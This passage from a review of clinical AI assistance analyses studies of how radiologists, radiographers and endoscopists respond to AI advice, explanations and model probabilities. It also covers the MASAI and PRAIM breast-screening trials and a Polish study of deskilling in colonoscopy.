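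This has worked for models that use hospital records instead of images. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded items. When researchers examined how it worked, they found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The prediction might fail if the hospital changed its visiting arrangements, a problem anyone could see once the visit appeared on a list of important items. But an image model has no entry labelled "age" to put on such a list. A developer can still compare its false-alarm rate in older and younger patients. This requires enough patients with reliable diagnoses, but no explanation of the model. A doctor treating one patient can't make this comparison, so it seems unwise to rely on her to detect bias.

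### Reasons, ranked lists and comparison images

An LLM can give its reasons in words, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and added none.

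| Format | GPT-4's accuracy alone | Radiologists' gain over working unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step format was clearly better than working unaided. Radiologists who saw it also followed correct advice more often than those who saw the other formats. Wrong advice was most persuasive as a ranked list, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses seems complete and discourages the reader from considering others. This is worrying because doctors are used to working with differential diagnoses, and a list looks more cautious than a single answer.

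Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably comes from GPT-4 being more accurate in that format. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. If right advice made radiologists 40 percentage points more accurate than wrong advice, as in Gaube's experiment, the extra right answers would explain about 2 points of the format's 7.2-point lead over the single diagnosis and 6 points of its 9.7-point lead over the list. The 6-point estimate is probably too high, because a radiologist could also find the right diagnosis further down the list.

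Radiologists' responses to right and wrong advice suggest that the format also had its own effect. If GPT-4 writes that a mass lies outside the kidney, the radiologist can check the scan. This is useful even if the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. But 20 cases provide few wrong answers to learn from, and the cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a published quiz that may have been in GPT-4's training data. With new patients, the model's reasoning could be wrong more often and still be just as fluent.

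Comparison images are another way to make a prediction easier to check. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a model's diagnosis of a chest X-ray next to four X-rays on which other physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. If the patient's X-ray looked nothing like the four, the physician would have a reason to doubt the model. The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays: three with comparison images, three with a heatmap, three with the diagnosis alone and three without assistance. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model was right on two thirds of them.

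| Assistance | Physicians' accuracy where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The first row shows how physicians did without AI output, a comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked. On the X-rays that the model got wrong, physicians did equally badly whether or not they saw its answer. Solomon and colleagues recognize that these X-rays may have been harder, but they also take the gap between the two columns as a sign that physicians trust AI too much. The first row contradicts this, since physicians who saw no AI output could not have been trusting it. The wrong advice did no measurable harm here, though unaided accuracy on these X-rays was already only 24% and could not have fallen much further.

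When the model was right, physicians did best with the comparison images, but the 5-point lead over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. The researchers describe the method's overall accuracy as 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays the model got right. Across all the X-rays, it was about 55%, compared with 38% for no assistance. None of the formats helped physicians when the model was wrong. Four examples of the predicted disease may not be enough to help them spot an error, because an X-ray can resemble the examples and still look more like something else. Also showing examples of the most likely alternative might help, but this experiment did not test that.

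### Confidence after right and wrong advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found the opposite relation between the model's errors and difficulty. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered first unaided, then after seeing a heatmap, and then after seeing the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

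Unaided participants were right 62% of the time on the examinations that the model got wrong, but only 49% on those it got right. Combining their judgments with the model's could therefore improve accuracy a lot. After all the feedback, participants' accuracy rose to 63% where the model was right and fell to 58% where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, slightly above the model's 57%. Only the improvement on examinations the model got right was statistically significant.

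The heatmap did not contribute to this gain. Accuracy where the model was right stayed at 49% until participants saw the diagnosis, and the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students by the end and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers, which fits the other evidence on experience. But unaided accuracy was only 52% on a yes-or-no question, barely better than chance. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture would be hard to see, so they had less reason to reject the model's advice than they would have had at a proper workstation.

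Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is in each output, so that they know when to be careful. This depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In two of Rainey's examples, the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in its correct one. It reported 99.3% confidence when it missed an abnormality and 83.6% when it correctly found one.

A doctor's low confidence could also serve as a warning. In Gaube's experiment, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some who followed bad advice seem to have had doubts. A hospital could ask for a second opinion whenever a doctor felt unsure. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on doctors' confidence in this way, though the study is a small preprint.

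One study tested software that underlines sentences in a child's medical record that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on the number of criteria met. The underlining lets clinicians see the evidence behind each suggestion. The 21 participants, about half of whom had completed their medical training, decided whether to refer each of four children for an autism evaluation, using the software for two of them.

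They were right in 24 of 42 decisions with the software and 28 of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Trainees account for most of the difference in confidence. Their confidence rose from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it, while their accuracy was 65% without it and 55% with it.

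When the software was wrong, trainees made only four decisions, all incorrect, and fully trained clinicians made six, of which four (67%) were correct. Six of these ten decisions were about one child, whose record contained a sentence saying that the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion agreed. Three of the six who read the same record without the software also reached the wrong conclusion, so the suggestion may have had little effect.

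Average confidence was 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. If a larger study confirmed this, a clinic that reviewed only the decisions its staff felt unsure about would be no more likely to catch the software's mistakes than one that picked cases at random.

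## Radiologists given model probabilities on chest X-rays

A label doesn't show the model's confidence. A model that puts the chance of pneumonia at 51% and one that puts it at 99% could both output "pneumonia", but a radiologist has much more reason to overrule the first. If she sees the probability, she can follow the model when it is nearly certain and rely on her own reading when it is not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 227 radiologists used probabilities this well. The radiologists also gave their own assessments as probabilities, so the researchers could compare these with what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from the same evidence.

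### X-rays with and without predictions and history

Most of the participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for US hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with predictions from CheXpert, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. CheXpert is a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses.

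The participants first studied 50 example X-rays with the model's output and had to correctly answer questions about the task. For each patient, they marked the probability of each finding on a slider, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which fluid, pus or blood clouds part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

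One group of 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without predictions and then again with them. The first two groups went through the conditions in random order, which avoids the main weakness of the COVID-19 reader studies, where everyone read unaided first.

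Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the reference standard was a panel of five chest specialists who saw the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%.

### No average gain from the model

The model had an area under the curve of 0.85 when measured against the panel, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the model's probability with an unaided radiologist's gave 0.88, so the predictions could have improved the radiologists' assessments. The table shows the results when radiologists received the predictions. If the panel judged a finding present and a radiologist gave it a 70% probability, her distance from the panel was 30 points.

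| Added to the X-ray | Change in distance from the panel (22.6 points without additions) | Change in distance from the model (21.2 points without additions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | +0.3 points | −4.0 points |
| Clinical history | −0.9 points | −0.1 points |

With the model's probabilities, the radiologists' assessments moved closer to the model's but no closer to the panel's, and they took about 4% longer. Only the model's effect in the last column and the history's effect in the middle column are statistically significant. Giving radiologists both the probabilities and the history brought no extra benefit.

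The benefit of the history is less secure than the paper's abstract suggests. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match how often the findings were present, the improvement shrank to 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The model's lead over the radiologists also depends on using the panel as the reference standard. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the model beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The predictions made radiologists slightly worse by these standards, but that comparison is biased against the model because unaided radiologists are likely to agree with each other.

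The average effect of roughly zero combines gains and losses. Predictions helped when the model gave a finding a probability near zero, and hurt when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but hurt those who were already confident that nothing was there. In the paper's first version, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wrote more mildly that predictions did not help uniformly. They have also circulated the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers are not peer-reviewed.

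### Two opinions about one picture

In log-odds, a Bayesian reader starts with her own estimate and adds an update for the model's prediction. The right size for the update depends on how much the prediction tells her beyond what she has already seen. Since she and the model have looked at the same X-ray, a high probability from the model partly repeats her own observation. Agarwal and colleagues describe a real radiologist with two weights:

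log-odds after advice = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × update from the model

The Bayesian reader has *b* = *d* = 1. A radiologist with *b* smaller than *d* gives the model too little weight compared with her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They call the opposite case, *b* larger than *d*, automation bias, a narrower use of the term than in the rest of this report. Separately, a radiologist may update as if the model's prediction were unrelated to her own reading, which they call signal dependence neglect.

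Suppose a radiologist looks at the X-ray of the woman with the cough and estimates a 70% chance of an airspace opacity, a log-odds of 0.85. The model gives 30%, or −0.85. About 15% of patients have an opacity, which is a log-odds of −1.73. The model's 30% is twice this base rate, so if the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, she should become *more* suspicious. Her log-odds should rise by about 0.89 (−0.85 + 1.73, calculated before rounding).

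But the model would usually give a higher probability for an opacity as clear as the one the radiologist thinks she sees, so 30% is a reason for doubt. Suppose half of the patients to whom she gives 70% and the model gives 30% have an opacity. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and the log-odds of 50% are zero, so the correct update is −0.85.

| Reader | Log-odds after advice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
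| Bayesian | 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 | 50% |
| Under-weights the model (*b* = 0.26) | 0.85 − 0.26 × 0.85 = 0.63 | 65% |
| Treats the model as independent | 0.85 + 0.89 = 1.74 | 85% |
| Makes both errors (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88) | 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.26 × 0.89 = 0.98 | 73% |

The last row uses the weights the researchers estimated for the actual participants. A radiologist with those weights moves from 70% to 73% when she should drop to 50%. If she had only under-weighted the model, she would have moved closer to the right answer without reaching it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader whose only error is under-weighting the model never makes a worse decision because of seeing it. Treating the model as independent can move her in the wrong direction, and in that case giving it a low weight reduces the error. If this radiologist gave the model full weight but still treated it as independent, she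 would end up at 85%.

The same two errors do less harm when the model's probability is close to 0% or 100%. If the radiologist estimates a 20% probability for another patient and the model gives 5%, well below the base rate, she lowers her estimate to about 18%. That change is in the right direction, though probably too small.

### Evidence for the two errors

To estimate the weights, the researchers compared the probabilities radiologists gave after seeing the model's predictions with those a Bayesian would have given. They calculated the Bayesian probabilities by using the same radiologists' unaided probabilities and the model's predictions to estimate how often each finding was present. The account in which radiologists treated the model as independent fitted much better than two in which they allowed for the overlap.

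The researchers also sorted the readings by how the independence error would affect the update:

| Update if the radiologist treats the model as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, too large | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

The gains in the first group almost exactly offset the losses in the other two, which explains why radiologists responded to a good model but did not improve overall. In the last group, a Bayesian would have moved 8.5 points closer to the panel.

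The evidence for under-weighting is weaker. When the researchers replaced the probabilities radiologists had stated with the adjusted ones, the weights were 0.60 for the model and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, so radiologists under-weighted the model barely more than their own reading. The independence account still fitted best, though all three accounts fitted worse than before. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. They also take no position on whether radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood how the model works. If radiologists misunderstood the model, telling them how often it and human readers make the same mistakes might help.

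### Who benefits

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions, so a hospital might hope to identify them in advance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for characteristics that predicted who would benefit, using data from 140 of the participants, covering 15 findings. They measured each radiologist's benefit as average error without the model minus average error with it. Neither experience, specialty nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited.

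This is compatible with Dratsch's mammography experiment, where experience helped only when the model's suggestion was wrong, which is seldom the case with an accurate model. In Agarwal's data, the effect also depended on how sure the model and the radiologist were about each case, and every radiologist sees both certain and uncertain cases.

Chance also makes it hard to find what predicts which radiologists benefit. In the larger of Yu's two groups, each radiologist read X-rays from only 30 patients with the model and 30 without. If a hospital gave the model only to its least accurate radiologists, their accuracy could move back towards the average by chance, and the hospital could mistake this for a benefit, as with Meng's difficult scans.

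*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis on three-dimensional mammography, likewise found no significant improvement with assistance among either junior or senior radiologists. How well radiologists know their own accuracy may matter more than seniority. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the model, presumably because they could better tell when they needed advice.

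### Dividing cases between the model and the radiologist

If radiologists gain nothing on average from seeing predictions, a hospital could instead use the predictions to decide who reads each X-ray. Swedish researchers have similarly sorted mammograms by a model's score. The hospital would then set a rule for when to rely on the model. Otherwise, the radiologist makes that choice, which determines *R* and *W* in the identity for assisted accuracy.

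Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and the model. The model runs first. Depending on the probability it gives, the model decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist decides with it. The calculation puts the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and the model's at zero. It counts a false alarm about half as much as a missed finding, which is the median trade-off the researchers inferred from the participants' recommendations.

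The best division of cases between radiologists and the model depends on the cost of a missed finding. If it is below $100, the model should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over the cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain. They should never handle more than about 51% of cases, though, and should read most of those without the prediction. The rest should stay with the model because, when it predicted with high confidence that there was no opacity, it matched the panel better than radiologists who had seen its prediction. Bayesian radiologists would read 79% of cases with the prediction in view if a missed finding cost $10,000.

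Compared with having unaided radiologists read everything, the most accurate division would reduce costly errors and save about $4.90 per X-ray. This result needs several conditions:

- The hospital is interested in one finding at a time. An X-ray with no opacity may still show an enlarged heart or a small tumour, and if a radiologist has to look for those anyway, automating the opacity decision saves little. Agarwal and colleagues consider their method best suited to referrals in which the finding of interest is clear.
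- Radiologists read the cases they receive as they did in the experiment. Someone who knows that the model has passed on only its uncertain cases may start to expect more disease.
- Training cannot correct the errors in updating. The participants had seen 50 examples and had little time to learn the model's habits, so longer training might make assisted reading worthwhile.
- The panel is right. Because the model loses its lead when other participants set the standard, its share of the cases would probably shrink too.

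Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation but leave them out of the calculation. They could include liability as an extra cost for cases that the model decides alone. If a hospital expected to pay $10 more per X-ray in legal claims and insurance for those cases, this would cancel out its savings on radiologists' time. That could happen even if the model missed no more disease than a radiologist, because a patient may find it easier to sue over an X-ray that no doctor looked at.

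Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that models work reliably only on common presentations, and that automating the easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones. They expect complacency and a rapid loss of expertise to follow, though theirs is an opinion piece and the speed of that loss is a prediction. Their point about rare disease is stronger, because the experiment's 324 patients were too few to show how the model handles a condition that affects one patient in a thousand. If the model confidently output "no opacity" for such a patient, the patient would go home without any radiologist having seen the X-ray.

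The model could also become less accurate if the patients change. A Stanford team developed CheXpert, and the experiment's X-rays also came from Stanford. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology models lost some accuracy on data from elsewhere, and another study in which models trained on mixed ages failed on children's wrist X-rays. A division of cases between the model and radiologists that works at Stanford could therefore give the model too many cases at another hospital. Toma and Yusupov suggest a second program that flags patients who differ from the training data. It could send those patients to a radiologist, but someone would have to check that it detects the differences that matter. A hospital could also have radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the model had cleared, which would reveal a decline in accuracy as well as cases of rare disease.

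### Agreement and clinical value

The radiologists in Agarwal's study came to agree more with a model that outperformed most of them, but their readings did not improve. Judged by agreement alone, this would have looked like a success. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers depend too heavily on such measures, including trust, acceptance and accuracy on the model's own task.

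One of their reasons is that people rarely accept or reject advice as a whole. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it that the model never suggested. Agarwal's slider records a partial change of mind better than a yes-or-no answer does, but it cannot record a new idea. Another is that a tool may be used differently in a study than in the hospital. A radiologist who considers a prediction carefully in an experiment may never see one in practice if it appears after she has filed her report.

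Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that the model's task is usually only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis from a model might still prompt a test that reveals the real problem, so a study that stops at the diagnosis could overstate the harm. But a wrong "normal" prompts no test, and the biased model in Jabbour's study worsened clinicians' treatment choices as well as their diagnoses. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for a tool, such as showing a patient the model's explanation to help her understand a decision.

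The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. It proposes keeping measures of reliance but using them in more realistic work, for instance by having radiologists write a diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, and by measuring what happens afterwards. It also warns against expecting results from a tool that acts as an assistant to carry over to one that acts as an alert. It argues that mixing these roles has caused confusion about when people and AI work well together, a question examined in a 2024 meta-analysis it cites by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

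I would keep accuracy on the model's task as a minimum requirement. A tool might help doctors explain their decisions to patients, but that is of little use if the decisions are wrong.

### Experiments with repeated exposure

Even a realistic experiment can mislead if it is short, because people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of assistance from algorithms, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi propose that trials estimate four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for one clinician after six months:

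| Clinician's history with the tool | Accuracy at six months |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 85% |
| Has had it throughout | 78% |
| Had it until today, now works without it | 74% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 5 points (85% against 80%). The habituation effect is a loss of 7 points (78% against 85%), perhaps because she has stopped checking the output. Their sum is the global effect, a loss of 2 points compared with never having had the tool. The skilling effect is a loss of 6 points in her unaided ability (74% against 80%). Vicente and Matute's experiments measured something like this last effect, but only over minutes.

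The usual trial designs can miss this pattern. Suppose a trial randomizes individual cases, so that the same clinician has the tool for some patients and not for others. If this partial use changed her as much as full use, she would score 78% with the tool and 74% without it. The tool would appear to add 4 points, although she would have done better had she never used it. Assigning each clinician to one condition throughout would reveal the loss of 2 points, but not that the tool helped at first. The hospital might then discard a useful tool when it could have addressed the complacency.

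Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing clinicians to four kinds of schedule. Some always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. At any point, researchers can then compare new users with experienced ones, and former users with clinicians who have never had it.

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment switched between conditions, so the same bias could have affected the results. The researchers found no sign that the order of conditions affected accuracy, and seeing a prediction in one session did not move a radiologist's answer closer to the model's in the next. But no participant read more than 240 X-rays, only half of them with predictions, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

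The new design assumes that the model stays the same during the trial and that one clinician's use of it does not affect her colleagues. These assumptions can fail because hospitals update software and trainees learn from the people around them. The design can also need more clinicians than the simpler trial to estimate the global effect with the same precision. A hospital that only wants to know whether to buy the tool could reasonably choose the simpler trial, if that trial runs long enough for clinicians' habits to settle.

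## AI in working practice: breast screening in Sweden and colonoscopy in Poland

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden randomized 105,934 women who came for routine breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and half had their mammograms read by radiologists with support from an AI model.

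In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious regions. The radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the images without them. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

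The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later count of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
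|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers (margin of error 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were almost no extra false alarms. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the trial measured the number of readings and most of those avoided were of low-risk mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read.

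### Why interval cancers matter more

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping patients, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm (detecting these is overdiagnosis) and others could have waited until the next round. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is better evidence of benefit. Interval cancers include those that screening should have caught, and they generally have a worse prognosis. In earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, 20–30% of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A reader study tests whether radiologists catch more of a known set of cancers, so it can't show whether interval cancers become less common.

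Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers, and the top of that range falls just within the limit.

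MASAI therefore gives good evidence that a screening programme can cut its readings by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI prevents them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference in interval cancers as an established reduction, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* likewise announces fewer missed cancers. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75, against 89 without) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

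Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and any harmless ones among them raise the measured sensitivity too.

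Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the difference of 65 must reflect cancers still undiagnosed in the control group. The next round will find some of these, and others might never have mattered. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

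### Sorting and assistance in the same group

The AI and control groups differed in more than the number of readers. Radiologists in the AI group also saw a risk score and, on some mammograms, marks, and they were instructed to recall the top 1%. Because these differences were all present at once, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

Sorting alone probably didn't produce the gain, since it directly removes the second reader from about 90% of mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But sorting also changes what radiologists expect. In earlier studies of this version of Transpara, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If MASAI was similar, roughly one mammogram in 18 on the double-reading list showed a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 on the single-reading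 list. A radiologist might search the first list harder even if the software had marked nothing.

To separate these effects, researchers would need at least two more groups, one with sorting but no visible scores or marks, and one with two readers and marks on the same mammograms. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI results, so the model could not influence the first readings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high score sent the mammogram to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. This is far below MASAI's 29%, but the studies differed in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of assistance.

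A hospital can adopt the whole MASAI procedure without knowing which part works. If it changes the procedure, for instance by letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, MASAI's results may no longer apply.

### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study covered many more women but did not randomize them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and both could choose between their usual software and an AI viewer from the company Vara. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if either radiologist used the AI viewer. Some of the researchers were Vara employees.

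The viewer tagged mammograms that the model classified as clearly normal, which were a little over half of the total. It also had a "safety net": if a radiologist called a mammogram unsuspicious but the model rated it highly suspicious, an alert outlined the region and prompted her to reconsider.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
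| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues base their conclusions on the adjusted figures, which show 17.6% more cancers detected and no increase in recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so their conclusions depend heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

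The results had to be adjusted because the "normal" tags appeared in the worklist before the radiologists chose their software. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the usual software had better tools for suspicious cases. As a result, 47% of mammograms in the control group lacked the tag, compared with 41% in the AI group. Nearly all the cancers were in untagged mammograms, so without adjustment, AI would have appeared to reduce detection even if it had no effect. This is confounding, in which something that influences the choice to use AI also affects how many cancers there are to find.

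The researchers discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the mammograms so that the two groups matched on the tag and on which radiologists had read them. This accounts for the habit they knew about, but untagged mammograms range from slightly unclear to obviously abnormal. If some radiologists turned to the AI viewer when an image worried them, more cancers would have ended up in the AI group, and the weighting would not fully correct for that.

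A check that replaced the AI with a simulated placebo produced an average difference of only 0.8%, which Eisemann and colleagues take to mean that no confounding remained. But the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, and the check kept the model's assumptions, so it could not detect a confounder missing from the model.

PRAIM's advantage is its breadth, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, compared with MASAI's sixteen radiologists at one reading centre and one make of machine. Both studies found more cancers, which makes it less likely that MASAI's result was peculiar to Malmö. However, PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 of that. The study also had not yet counted interval cancers, so its evidence of benefit to patients is weaker.

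### Alerts that radiologists accepted and rejected

PRAIM's safety net recorded the radiologist's judgment before the alert appeared, so it provides some direct evidence about reliance on the AI. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Doctors then diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The count of 204 doesn't depend on how similar the control group was to the AI group.

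Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. A radiologist who knows that an alert will follow may also read less carefully the first time, so some of the 204 could be cancers she would have found without the safety net.

The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. If cancer had been as common in those women as in the women whose alerts the radiologists accepted, about 219 of the rejected alerts would have been correct. If none of those women had cancer, every rejection was right. Only two or three years of follow-up can show which is closer to the truth, so nobody could calculate *R* or *W* from the published results.

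The "normal" tags raise the opposite concern, that radiologists may have relaxed when they saw them. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). They also read tagged mammograms quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group, which doesn't suggest carelessness, and the number of cancers is small.

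MASAI provides even less evidence about reliance, because its radiologists saw the risk score from the start. They were also instructed to recall the women with the top 1% of scores. This covered about 530 women in a group with 1,110 recalls, and a radiologist who recalled one of them may have been following the protocol without trusting the model. The model's real errors are mostly unknown until later, unlike the errors that Dratsch planted.

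### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

Working with a model may also change how doctors perform without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

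In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks possible polyps, as part of a trial in which it was used on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation and the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
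|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall occurred at all four centres and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

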